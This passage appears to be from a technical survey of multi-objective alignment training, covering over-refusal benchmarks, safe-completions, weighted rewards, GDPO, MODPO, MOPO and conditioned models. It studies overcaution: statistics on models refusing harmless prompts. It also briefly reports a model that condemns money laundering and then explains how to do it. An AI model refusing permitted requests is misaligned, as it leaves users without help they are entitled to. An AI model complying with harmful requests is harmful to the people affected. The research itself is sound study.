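Some benchmarks measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. According to *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), OR-Bench and XSTest both use prompts that sound risky but are harmless in context. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) fine-tunes a model to give fixed refusals to unsafe prompts, which provides a useful baseline. The table compares this model's XSTest results with those of constrained models.

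| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, in Kim and colleagues' SafeDPO study | 3.2% | 84.5% | GPT-5.1 |
| SafeDPO, in the same study | 12.4% | 100% | GPT-5.1 |
| Safe RLHF, in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | up to 11.6% | 89.5% | People |
| CS-RLHF, in the same paper | up to 10.0% | 95.5% | People |
| Fixed refusals, in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* | 9.2% | 76.0% | GPT-4o |

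The "up to" figures count every harmless prompt for which people did not accept the answer, and some of those answers may have failed for other reasons.

Safe RLHF's two rates differ by more than eight points, so training runs and judges matter about as much as the method does, and comparisons are more reliable within a study. The fixed-refusal model refused about one harmless prompt in eleven and failed to refuse about one harmful prompt in four, which suggests that teaching a model to refuse doesn't by itself teach it when to refuse.

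Preference training can make over-refusal worse even without a harmlessness limit. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a round of DPO raised the share of safe responses on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, from 85.95% to 94.22%. Over-refusal accuracy, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse, fell from 91.84% to 80.67%. Simpler ways of selecting the preference pairs raised safety to 100% but lowered over-refusal accuracy to as little as 51.82%.

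Over-refusal rates are much higher on OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports rates of 50.4 and 51.4, apparently in percent, for two models after DPO. Neither model had a cost budget, so these rates reflect how demanding the benchmark is and can't be used to measure what a budget adds.

### Removing the reward for refusing

RePO replaces every negative cost with zero, which removes the reason for the lower bound. A careful answer and a refusal then both have a cost of zero, so the model can meet the limit with careful answers alone.

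But the floor only treats safe responses equally if the cost model scores them as safe. The lock-picking answer would still have a cost of 0.80, and refusing would still avoid that cost. RePO's ideal distribution may also not prevent over-refusal in practice, since SafeDPO aims at the same one and still refused more harmless prompts than the other methods in its study. A network can apply what it learns from dangerous prompts to harmless ones that look similar.

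*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to this kind of transfer. During pretraining, a network learns similar representations for toxic prompts and harmless prompts that look toxic, so training it to refuse the toxic ones also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones. The proposed remedy is to separate the two kinds of prompt with contrastive learning before safety training.

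Another remedy is to reward helpfulness on harmless prompts during safety training. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, mix such prompts into reinforcement learning to keep the model from defaulting to refusal. On a harmful prompt, the reward for the final answer is 1 minus the highest harm score from a moderation classifier, so a bare refusal gets nearly the maximum reward. Refusing lowers the reward only on the harmless prompts, where a reward model and a language-model judge score helpfulness.

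Their prompts come from ordinary instruction-following tasks, which may be too unlike the harmless queries that models wrongly refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models are more likely to reject harmless queries that resemble the phrases associated with refusal in their safety data. Training on harmless prompts matched to those phrases substantially reduced over-refusal and preserved the defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The study counted refusals mainly by keywords, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

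When the limit applies to average cost, adding harmless prompts also loosens the limit on dangerous ones, as in the earlier example of safety compensation. If the cost model wrongly flags harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, those prompts instead tighten the limit and raise λ. A developer who adds harmless prompts should therefore measure cost on the dangerous prompts separately.

A more direct remedy is a second constraint that limits refusals. Hounie and colleagues set a separate limit for each training prompt, including a cap on refusals for the safe prompts. Their model refused all the held-out harmful prompts and lost 5% in win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions. Models trained with an average limit or a baseline method lost 9% at the same refusal rate. However, ordinary instructions are easy to tell apart from harmful ones, so this result doesn't show how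 the method handles safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The cap has to apply only to harmless prompts. If the model in the three-response example could refuse at most 30% of the time, its lowest possible average cost would be −1.6, so it could not meet a budget of −2 and λ would keep rising.

### Grading how a model refuses

Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards use a language model as a grader to estimate the probability that each of a list of short statements about a response is true, such as "the response contains a short apology", "it contains judgmental language" or "it complies with the request". Rules then rank the possible responses according to the type of prompt. When the model being trained should refuse, a response that briefly apologizes and says it can't help ranks highest, a preachy refusal ranks lower, and disallowed content ranks last. When it should answer, any refusal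 ranks low.

The total reward adds these features to the score from a reward model that learned from helpfulness data alone:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the graded features, and the weights w come from fitting. For every pair in which one response should rank above another, the fit minimizes

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

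Suppose a harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 3 and a proper refusal has a score of 1. A weight of −3 on "contains disallowed content" lowers the harmful answer's total to 0, which puts the refusal ahead by 1 and brings the loss to zero. There are so few weights that fitting them takes minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

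| Training signal | No disallowed content, human evaluation | Harmless prompts answered, human evaluation | No disallowed content on unsafe WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards recovered almost all of the helpfulness lost by training on human labels. But about 4% of its responses to unsafe WildChat prompts contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. The researchers did the human evaluation themselves, with the model names hidden. The WildChat scores use the same statements as the training reward, but two independent classifiers ranked the three models in the same order.

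Rule-based rewards need an accurate grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%. With small graders, the trained model mainly learned to refuse, and over-refusal fell as the grader grew. A model trained with rule-based rewards can therefore still satisfy the harmlessness limit by refusing too often if the grader can't tell needless refusals from necessary ones. The policy determines what counts as a good refusal, and this one calls for short refusals without explanation, close to what Constitutional AI was designed to avoid.

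### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed its approach to safety training in 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to either comply with or refuse each request makes its response depend too much on wording. Their example is two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded malicious.

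Safe-completions training scores the response. In the first stage, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one model scores safety s from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations, and another scores helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

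reward = h · s

A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. A bare refusal has a high s but a low h, so it earns little. Some invented scores show how this works:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer, mild violation | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High-level answer within the policy | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
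| Refusal with alternatives | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The bare refusal is no longer an easy way to get a high reward. But the mild violation scores slightly higher than the high-level answer, so the reward doesn't strictly enforce the policy, even though the paper describes strict enforcement as its aim. Taking logarithms turns the product into log h + log s, a weighted sum with equal weights. The method has no multiplier or budget, and the trade-off depends on how the two scoring models use their scales.

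OpenAI tested the idea with two models that differed only in their safety training. External reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap between GPT-5 Thinking and o3 was similar, but those two models differ in many other ways.

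Unsafe responses also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, language-model graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The automatic helpfulness scores are weaker evidence than the human comparisons, though the latter come from OpenAI's own study. The automatic rubric gives a hard refusal the lowest mark, 1 out of 4, so a method that replaces hard refusals with explanations will score higher almost by definition. The largest gain in the controlled test, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, where refusals are most common. That test also showed a small loss of safety on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the paper suggests the harms involved were less severe.

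### When refusing is right

Many refusals are correct, and a low refusal rate can mean that a model also helps with harmful requests. Mu and colleagues' helpfulness-only model answered 99.5% of the harmless XSTest prompts they used, but almost a third of its responses to unsafe WildChat prompts contained disallowed content. Over-refusal figures mean little without the harmful-compliance rate, so *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* measures both.

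OpenAI's safe-completions policy also keeps refusals. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to someone else. *ALTSTEER* (2026) goes further, leaving the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged and changing only the content of refusals so that they include explanations and alternatives.

*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) finds that different detectors give different refusal rates for the same responses. A search for stock phrases misses polite refusals that use unusual wording, while the classifier in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* counts any explanation that redirects the user as a refusal. *The Tokens Strike Back* also warns that a drop in stock refusal openings can overstate the drop in refusals. Training that teaches a model to refuse more gracefully could therefore appear to fix over-refusal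 when users still get no answer.

A keyword detector could also make the opposite error and count a harmful response as a refusal. For example, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* quotes a response from the Safe RLHF model that calls money laundering highly illegal, advises against it and then describes how to do it. The reward used for safe-completions can also miss harm, because it scores one response at a time. Someone could combine high-level answers from separate conversations into a procedure that the model would never have given in one reply.

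## Weighted sums of objectives and multi-objective preference optimization

OpenAI's safe-completions reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, which fixes one trade-off between them. A weighted sum makes the trade-off adjustable. The developer picks objective weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which usually add up to 1, and trains a model to

maximize E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Each r is the score from one reward model, and a cost c can enter the sum as −c. The best model has the same closed form as in ordinary RLHF, with the weighted sum in place of the single reward.

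To plot the Pareto front, a developer has to train a separate model for each set of weights. With weights in steps of 0.2, two objectives require 6 training runs, three require 21 and five require 126. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) spent 8.95 GPU hours training a single model that takes the weights as input, which they put at about a tenth of the compute needed to train a model for every set of weights.

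As Lee and colleagues note, a model that maximizes a sum with only positive weights is always on the Pareto front. Any model that did better on one objective and no worse on the others would have a higher sum. This guarantee fails when a weight is zero, because another model could then do better on that objective alone and have the same sum.

### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced models

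The earlier example with three responses to a dangerous prompt shows how hard it is to choose weights in advance. If harmlessness is −c, the full harmful answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, the careful answer scores 1 and 1, and the refusal scores 0 and 3. Helpfulness has weight w, harmlessness has weight 1 − w, and β is 0.1, as in Safe RLHF.

| w | Harmful | Careful | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
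|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.12 | 2.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 1.88 | −1.63 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

The careful answer has the highest weighted score only when w is between 0.667 and 0.75. A developer who tried weights in steps of 0.2 would get only models that nearly always refuse or nearly always give the harmful answer, and might conclude that no weight would produce the careful answer.

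### Why weights can reach the whole front in theory

Suppose that a model may follow any output distribution. For any two models A and B, a third model can then answer like A with probability α and like B otherwise. Its average reward on each objective is α times A's average plus 1 − α times B's, so in a plot of average rewards it lies on the line segment between A and B. The set of reachable average rewards is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

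Because a convex set has no dents, one can draw a straight line through any point on its front with the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line gives the weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum in the set. No weight can be negative, because the developer could then raise the sum by making that objective worse, and the point would not be on the front.

In the three-response example, the reachable set is a triangle with one response at each corner, and the front consists of the two sides that meet at the careful answer. Without a KL penalty, the optimum is a single corner for most weights, and at w = 0.75 the harmful and careful answers tie. As in the earlier toy problem, the KL penalty breaks such ties. The argument about lines still holds with the penalty, since a mixture's KL divergence is never higher than the weighted average of its components'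 divergences, and one can treat low KL divergence as another objective.

A real network may be unable to imitate the mixture. Averaging two networks' parameters doesn't in general average their output distributions, so the front of reachable points may have a dent, and a weighted sum never selects a point inside it. This is why no fixed weight selected the middle model in the earlier example with only three reachable models. Li and colleagues add that the problem is no longer concave in a network's parameters, so training can also settle on a model that isn't the best one for the chosen objective weights.

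Picking at random between two models for each request can always fill a dent in the Pareto front between them, but the averages hide what individual users get. A service that gave half its users the harmful answer and refused the other half might average 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. If a careful answer scored 1 and 0.4, the random service would have better averages than one that always gave the careful answer. Weighted sums and limits on average cost both have this problem.

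### Scales, overlapping rewards and conflicting gradients

Weights reflect each objective's relative influence only if the rewards have similar spreads. If helpfulness scores vary by about 10 points among the responses to a prompt and harmlessness scores by about 1, equal weights give helpfulness about ten times as much influence on which response scores highest.

When several rewards in a weighted sum measure nearly the same thing, that thing is counted more than once. With equal weights on two almost identical helpfulness models and one harmlessness model, harmlessness gets a third of the total weight instead of half. Rewards can also overlap because one depends on another. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses seven rewards to train models to write code. Four of them check whether the program has valid syntax, compiles, runs without errors and passes all the tests, with weights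 of 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.60. Each of these steps requires the one before it, so a program with a syntax error fails all four and loses 0.95, although the weight on syntax is only 0.05.

Training can also improve an easy objective while a hard one gets worse. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Developers can't always tell in advance which objective will be easy. In a tool-calling task with equally weighted rewards, *SAW* (2026) reports that the correctness reward levelled off early while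 the format reward kept changing.

Finally, the gradients of different objectives can conflict. Suppose the gradient for one objective has length 1, the gradient for another has length 3, and their dot product is −1.5. With equal weights, a small step changes the first objective in proportion to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 and the second in proportion to 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75, so the first gets worse while the second improves. If the weights sum to 1, any weight on the first objective between 0.6 and about 0.86 would improve both. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, point out that conflicting gradients can undo progress on an objective the model had already learned, and that their own reweighting method does not prevent this.

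### Normalizing each reward separately

Much of the 2026 work on these problems starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares them. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several objectives, developers usually add up the weighted rewards and then normalize the total.

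Liu and colleagues give an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. Normalizing the summed rewards within the group gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, so the advantages are ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that summing first gives the same signal to different combinations of rewards with the same weighted total. That is acceptable in itself, because a weighted sum treats such combinations as equally good. Losing the size of the gap is a defect, because prompts whose responses barely differ then count as much as prompts whose responses differ a lot. Dropping the division would fix this, but when Liu and colleagues tried it on tool calling, the trained model never produced the correct format.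 This may be because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the tests. Averaged over five tool-calling runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, correct formatting was 80.66% with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO, and accuracy was 32.81% and 30.18%. In mathematics, across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one, and it produced fewer overlong answers in all fifteen. But on AIME, the hardest of the benchmarks, all three models were less accurate after GDPO training than before any training. *Two is better than one* (2026) also found that accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalized separately, but gradually fell when the rewards were added before normalization.

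Separate normalization has its own drawback, because dividing by a reward's spread makes rare failures count heavily. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers are correct, one correct answer is too long, and all the other answers are short enough. The long answer gets −3.75 for length, while a wrong answer gets −0.97 for correctness. In total, the long correct answer scores −2.78 and a short wrong answer scores −0.72, so training penalizes the correct answer more. Adding the raw rewards would have given the two answers equal totals.

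Wang and colleagues address this problem by shrinking the weight of an objective that the model has nearly mastered:

new weight = w · (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the batch's average reward as a share of the possible range, and γ sets how strongly the weight shrinks. In the example, s is 15/16 for length and 1/2 for correctness. With γ = 1, the long correct answer scores 0.25 and the short wrong answer −0.47, so the correct answer now ranks higher. The method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, but each result comes from a single training run.

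This reweighting looks risky for safety. If 98% of responses are harmless, the weight on harmlessness falls to a fiftieth of its original value, though the remaining failures are probably serious. A reward that can't reach its nominal maximum has the opposite problem, because it keeps a high weight after the model has stopped improving on it.

Hu and colleagues change only the divisor, replacing the standard deviation of the total with a figure based on the correlations between rewards, so that a reward with a large spread doesn't dominate the divisor. Every response to a prompt has the same divisor, so this changes how much each prompt counts but not which response ranks higher, and a reward with a large spread still dominates the ranking. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method solved 24.12% of 228 programming problems, compared with 15.79% for GRPO and 16.23% for GDPO. The results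 also weaken the case for GDPO, which on average across four coding benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three model sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the fourth.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of training logs, none of four GDPO variants beat the existing baseline. One ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable, so the results partly reflect implementation problems. *What Broke & Why* recommends keeping correctness as the dominant signal and giving the other rewards only to correct answers.

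Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. When they gated the length reward, giving it only to correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With gating, changing the weight on length had more predictable effects. Gating seems the better-supported remedy when one objective clearly comes first, but the result is no longer a plain weighted sum. Most of these experiments used rewards that a program can check, so they are weaker evidence about balancing human judgements of helpfulness and harm.

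### MODPO: weighted objectives without reinforcement learning

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization) trains on stored comparisons, like DPO. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, derive it by running the closed form for a weighted sum backwards. Let r₁ be harmlessness with weight 1 − w, and r₂ helpfulness with weight w. The closed form gives

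(1 − w) · r₁ + w · r₂ = β · log(π/π₀) + β · log Z

Solving for helpfulness gives

r₂ = (β/w) · log(π/π₀) − ((1 − w)/w) · r₁, plus a constant for each prompt

As in DPO, the constant cancels when one compares two responses, and the loss for a helpfulness pair becomes

−log σ((β/w) · [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))] − m)

m = ((1 − w)/w) · [r₁(chosen) − r₁(rejected)]

The margin m is the weighted gap in harmlessness between the two responses. It comes from a reward model that the developer trains once on the harmlessness comparisons and reuses for every w. At w = 1 the margin is zero, so the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

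Suppose β = 1 and w = 0.5, and the more helpful response scores 1 higher on helpfulness but 2 lower on harmlessness, so the margin is −2. The average loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals the true helpfulness gap of 1, which happens when the log odds of the more helpful response fall by 0.5. The model therefore learns to give that response less often. The weighted sum gives the same change, 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

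MODPO therefore has the same ideal solution as RLHF on the weighted sum. The equivalence requires enough comparisons, an accurate reward model for the margin and a network that can represent the solution.

A simpler method adds the DPO losses for the two datasets, weighted by w and 1 − w, but this averages preference probabilities instead of rewards. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's for helpfulness and 10 lower for harmlessness, helpfulness annotators prefer it 73% of the time and harmlessness annotators almost never do. With equal weights, minimizing the combined loss gives a preference probability of about 37%, or a score gap of −0.55, whereas the weighted sum of rewards gives −4.5. A larger harmlessness gap would barely change the −0.55, because the harmlessness preference is already close to zero.

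Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, with six values of w from 0 to 1. In a controlled version, two existing reward models relabelled the data and later scored the results. MODPO's front was at least as good as weighted RLHF's. MODPO did better on helpfulness, while RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is a safe strategy that is easy to find through reinforcement learning. MODPO also beat the combined loss and averaging the parameters of separately tuned models. The front looked similar when the team trained on the original human labels and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

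The other task was to write long answers to questions using a Wikipedia passage, with overall human preference paired in turn with relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. MODPO did better than weighted RLHF on all three pairs, but the reward models that scored the answers were the ones used in training. In both tasks, the researchers tested the models repeatedly during training and plotted only the results that lay on a front. The fronts therefore show what each method can achieve with a well-chosen stopping point.

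The saving in computation is clearer. On the safety task, training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with weighted RLHF. On the question-answering task, it took 9.4 hours with MODPO and 34.0 with weighted RLHF. Training a model for each of six weights on the safety task would take about 24 hours instead of 83. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human evaluators, tested at most three objectives, and assumed that people's preferences combine as a weighted sum.

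### MOPO: one objective, with minimums for the others

MOPO (multi-objective preference optimization) also uses stored comparisons but replaces the weights with limits. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis, sets the limits on win rates instead of reward scores. A response's win rate on an objective is the probability that someone judging that objective would prefer it to a response from the model that generated the data. Let p be the win rate on the main objective and q the win rate on another. The problem is

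maximize E[p] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[q] ≥ a chosen minimum

and for a given multiplier λ, the best model is proportional to π₀ · exp((p + λq)/β).

Like the probabilities in CS-RLHF, win rates lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far very safe responses can offset harmful ones. But a harmful answer and a catastrophic one may both lose nearly every comparison, so both would have a q close to zero.

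Stored data gives only a rough estimate of q, so MOPO reweights the data to make the estimate as low as possible, within a set KL divergence, and requires this pessimistic estimate to meet the minimum. It then trains the language model to imitate the stored responses, giving more weight to those that the ideal model would produce more often.

The thesis supports this approach with a synthetic test in which prompts x and responses y are numbers between 0 and 1 and the Pareto front is known. Agnihotri trained DPO policies on labels for each reward separately, on pairs where both labels agreed, and on labels from a weighted sum of the rewards. All of them missed large parts of the front. Choosing the response with the highest r₁ among those that met a minimum for r₂ came close to the front, and *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that MOPO recovers it accurately.

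The test is less damaging to weighted sums than it seems. One pair of reward functions was

r₁ = eˣ + √y − y and r₂ = −sin x − y²

For any prompt, r₁ is highest at y = 0.25 and r₂ at y = 0, so the best trade-offs lie between these values. A weighted sum can reach all of them if the weights vary; equal weights, for instance, select y ≈ 0.15. A policy trained on only one weighting therefore misses the other trade-offs.

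The other pair was

r₁ = (x + y)² and r₂ = log((1 + x)/(1 + y))

Raising y always increases r₁ and lowers r₂, so every response trades one reward against the other. Both rewards are convex in y, so any weighted sum is highest at y = 0 or y = 1, and no weights select a response in between. Setting a minimum for r₂ can select one. But the responses in between aren't on the Pareto front if a policy may choose at random. For the prompt x = 0, always answering y = 0.5 gives rewards of 0.25 and −0.41, while choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives averages of 0.50 and −0.35, which are both better. This example therefore favors constraints over weighted sums when a system must give one fixed response, but language models can sample their responses.

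In practice, MOPO also changes its minimum win rates during training. It periodically makes a recent version of the model the new reference and resets each minimum to that version's win rate multiplied by a relaxation factor. The developer therefore chooses how much loss to tolerate at each reset, but not a final minimum. With a factor of 0.9, a win rate of 0.70 could fall to 0.63 and then 0.57 if each version dropped to its minimum.

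### A weight or a limit as something a person can set

Agnihotri asks what a preference such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to imply. These weights have no fixed meaning, because their effect depends on the scale of each score and, as in Liu and colleagues' length experiments, on how hard each objective is.

A limit can be stated in terms that people can check, such as "at most 5% of answers may exceed 4,000 tokens." A developer who could accept 12% overlong answers for higher accuracy on AIME could have set the limit at 12%. A limit on a win rate is similarly clear, but a limit on a raw cost-model score, such as Safe RLHF's budget of −3, is not.

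A limit doesn't specify how much an improvement is worth, though. Once the limit is met, extra safety counts for nothing, and a slightly stricter limit may greatly reduce reward. In the three-response example with β = 1, lowering the cost budget from 0 to −1 reduces the average reward after the KL penalty from 1.21 to 0.86, and a budget of −2 reduces it to 0.22. The multiplier λ is the rate at which this value falls as the budget tightens, and it rises from 0.23 to 0.48 to 0.83 across the three budgets. Developers who set a budget should therefore also check the final λ, since it is the weight their limit implied. When two goals differ only in taste, such as humour and brevity, there is usually no natural place to put a limit, and weights are the more honest choice.

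## Choosing the balance after training: conditioned models and combined decoding

Weighting the objectives works well for matters of taste, but people want different balances, and training a separate model for each one is too expensive. A developer can instead train one model that takes the weights as an input, or leave existing models unchanged and combine their scores during generation.

### Giving the weights to the model

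To train a conditioned model, the developer samples new weights w from a distribution p for each prompt, gives them to the model, and scores the response by the weighted sum of the rewards, minus the usual KL penalty. If training has worked, a user can then specify any weights and get the matching behaviour.

Three methods from 2024 let users set the balance in different ways. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) puts it in the prompt as target scores instead of weights. It scores stored responses with each reward model, adds the scores in front of the prompts, and fine-tunes the model to produce the matching responses. At inference, a separate formula converts the user's weights into target scores. RiC avoids reinforcement learning, but the developer has to know the range of each reward, and the model learns to imitate responses with given scores more than to improve on them.

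*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Panacea and Conditional Language Policy (CLP) put the objective weights into the network. Panacea uses a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes each layer while the original parameters stay frozen. The adapter can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each multiplied by a number called a singular value, and Panacea sets some of these values to the objective weights. CLP keeps several copies of certain parameters in the layers that relate each token to earlier ones, and mixes the copies in proportions that depend on the objective weights.

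### MOC: matching rewards to weights

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to putting the weights in the prompt. Its method, MOC (Multi-Objective Control), places a marker and a numerical weight for each objective before every question. It trains the model with PPO on 11 fixed pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.

MOC adds a second objective to the weighted sum. It penalizes the model when the mean squared gap between its average rewards and the weights exceeds 0.1, so a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness acts as a target for the helpfulness score. At each update, the algorithm sets how much each objective counts by looking for an update direction that improves both. It estimates that direction from quantities that PPO already computes, which keeps the computation close to that of ordinary RLHF. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on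 one 48 GB graphics card.

The target has an odd consequence. Before comparing rewards with weights, MOC rescales each reward to

(r − mean) / (2 · standard deviation) + 1

so an average response scores 1. With weights of 0.9 on harmlessness and 0.1 on helpfulness, the targets lie 0.2 standard deviations below average for harmlessness and 1.8 below average for helpfulness. The penalty therefore pushes helpfulness down. Someone who cares little about an objective doesn't usually want it to be bad, so some of MOC's control may come from making responses worse than necessary.

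The results were still good. He and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on two pairs of objectives and measured each front by its hypervolume. For two objectives, this is the area of the plot, measured from a fixed poor reference point, containing every point that at least one of the method's models matches or beats on both rewards. A larger area means a better or wider front.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
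|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| RiC | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Separate model for each weight | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Averaging parameters (Rewarded Soups) | 6.10 | 8.91 |

In the ideal case, a conditioned model can't beat models trained separately for each weight. The separate models covered only five weights, compared with eleven for MOC, and may not have trained for long enough. So the comparison supports MOC as an efficient method but doesn't show that conditioning improves on what separate training could achieve.

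### Choosing which weights to train on

A model learns little about weights that rarely appear in training. Methods commonly draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter α for each objective. With two objectives and α = (1, 1), all balances are equally likely. With α = (0.5, 0.5), a weight falls below 0.1 or above 0.9 about 41% of the time. With α = (5, 5), this happens only about 0.2% of the time.

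Lee and colleagues found that the best setting depends on the objectives. On the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data, (5, 5) was the best of three fixed settings for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, but the worst for humour against helpfulness, where it collapsed the Pareto front.

Their method, MAESTRO (October 2026), adjusts the distribution during training. The model reads an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Each round has three steps:

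1. The model answers 8 prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution.
2. An adversary changes α to make weights with low scores more likely. It multiplies each αᵢ by exp(−η · gᵢ), where gᵢ estimates how much the average score would rise if αᵢ rose. With η = 0.1 and gᵢ = −0.12, αᵢ grows by 1.2%.
3. The model answers 64 more prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO updates it on the weighted sum of rewards.

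For the adversary's scores, MAESTRO replaces each reward with a smoothed rank within the batch, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate.

The argument for an adversary is that an average can hide poor performance on some weights. If 10% of the sampled weights are hard, a change that gains one point on the other 90% and loses one point on the hard ones still raises the average by 0.8 points.

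But a low score doesn't always mean the model can improve. In the earlier example with three responses, let w be the weight on helpfulness. The best response scores the largest of 4w − 2, 1 and 3 − 3w, which is 3 at w = 0, 1 at w = 0.7 and 2 at w = 1. Even a perfect model scores lowest near w = 0.7, so the adversary would keep choosing weights there. Comparing each score with the best achievable one would solve this, but measuring those best scores requires the separate models that the method is supposed to replace.

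Lee and colleagues compared the methods on BeaverTails prompts with Llama-2-7B. The table gives averages over five runs, and the lowest score is the weighted reward at the weights where the method did worst.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Lowest score, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Lowest score, humour–helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |
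| Bone Soups (parameter averaging) | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |

The two studies use different data, so their hypervolumes aren't comparable. MAESTRO's lead over the other methods is large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 0.5 in hypervolume. But Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea, and they left out MO-ODPO, another prompt-based method, because its front collapsed in their setup. The original MO-ODPO study had reported a good front.

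MAESTRO helped much less when the objectives hardly conflicted. On Reddit post summarization, it had a hypervolume of 1.48, compared with 1.47 for Bone Soups, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the researchers used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same response at every weight.

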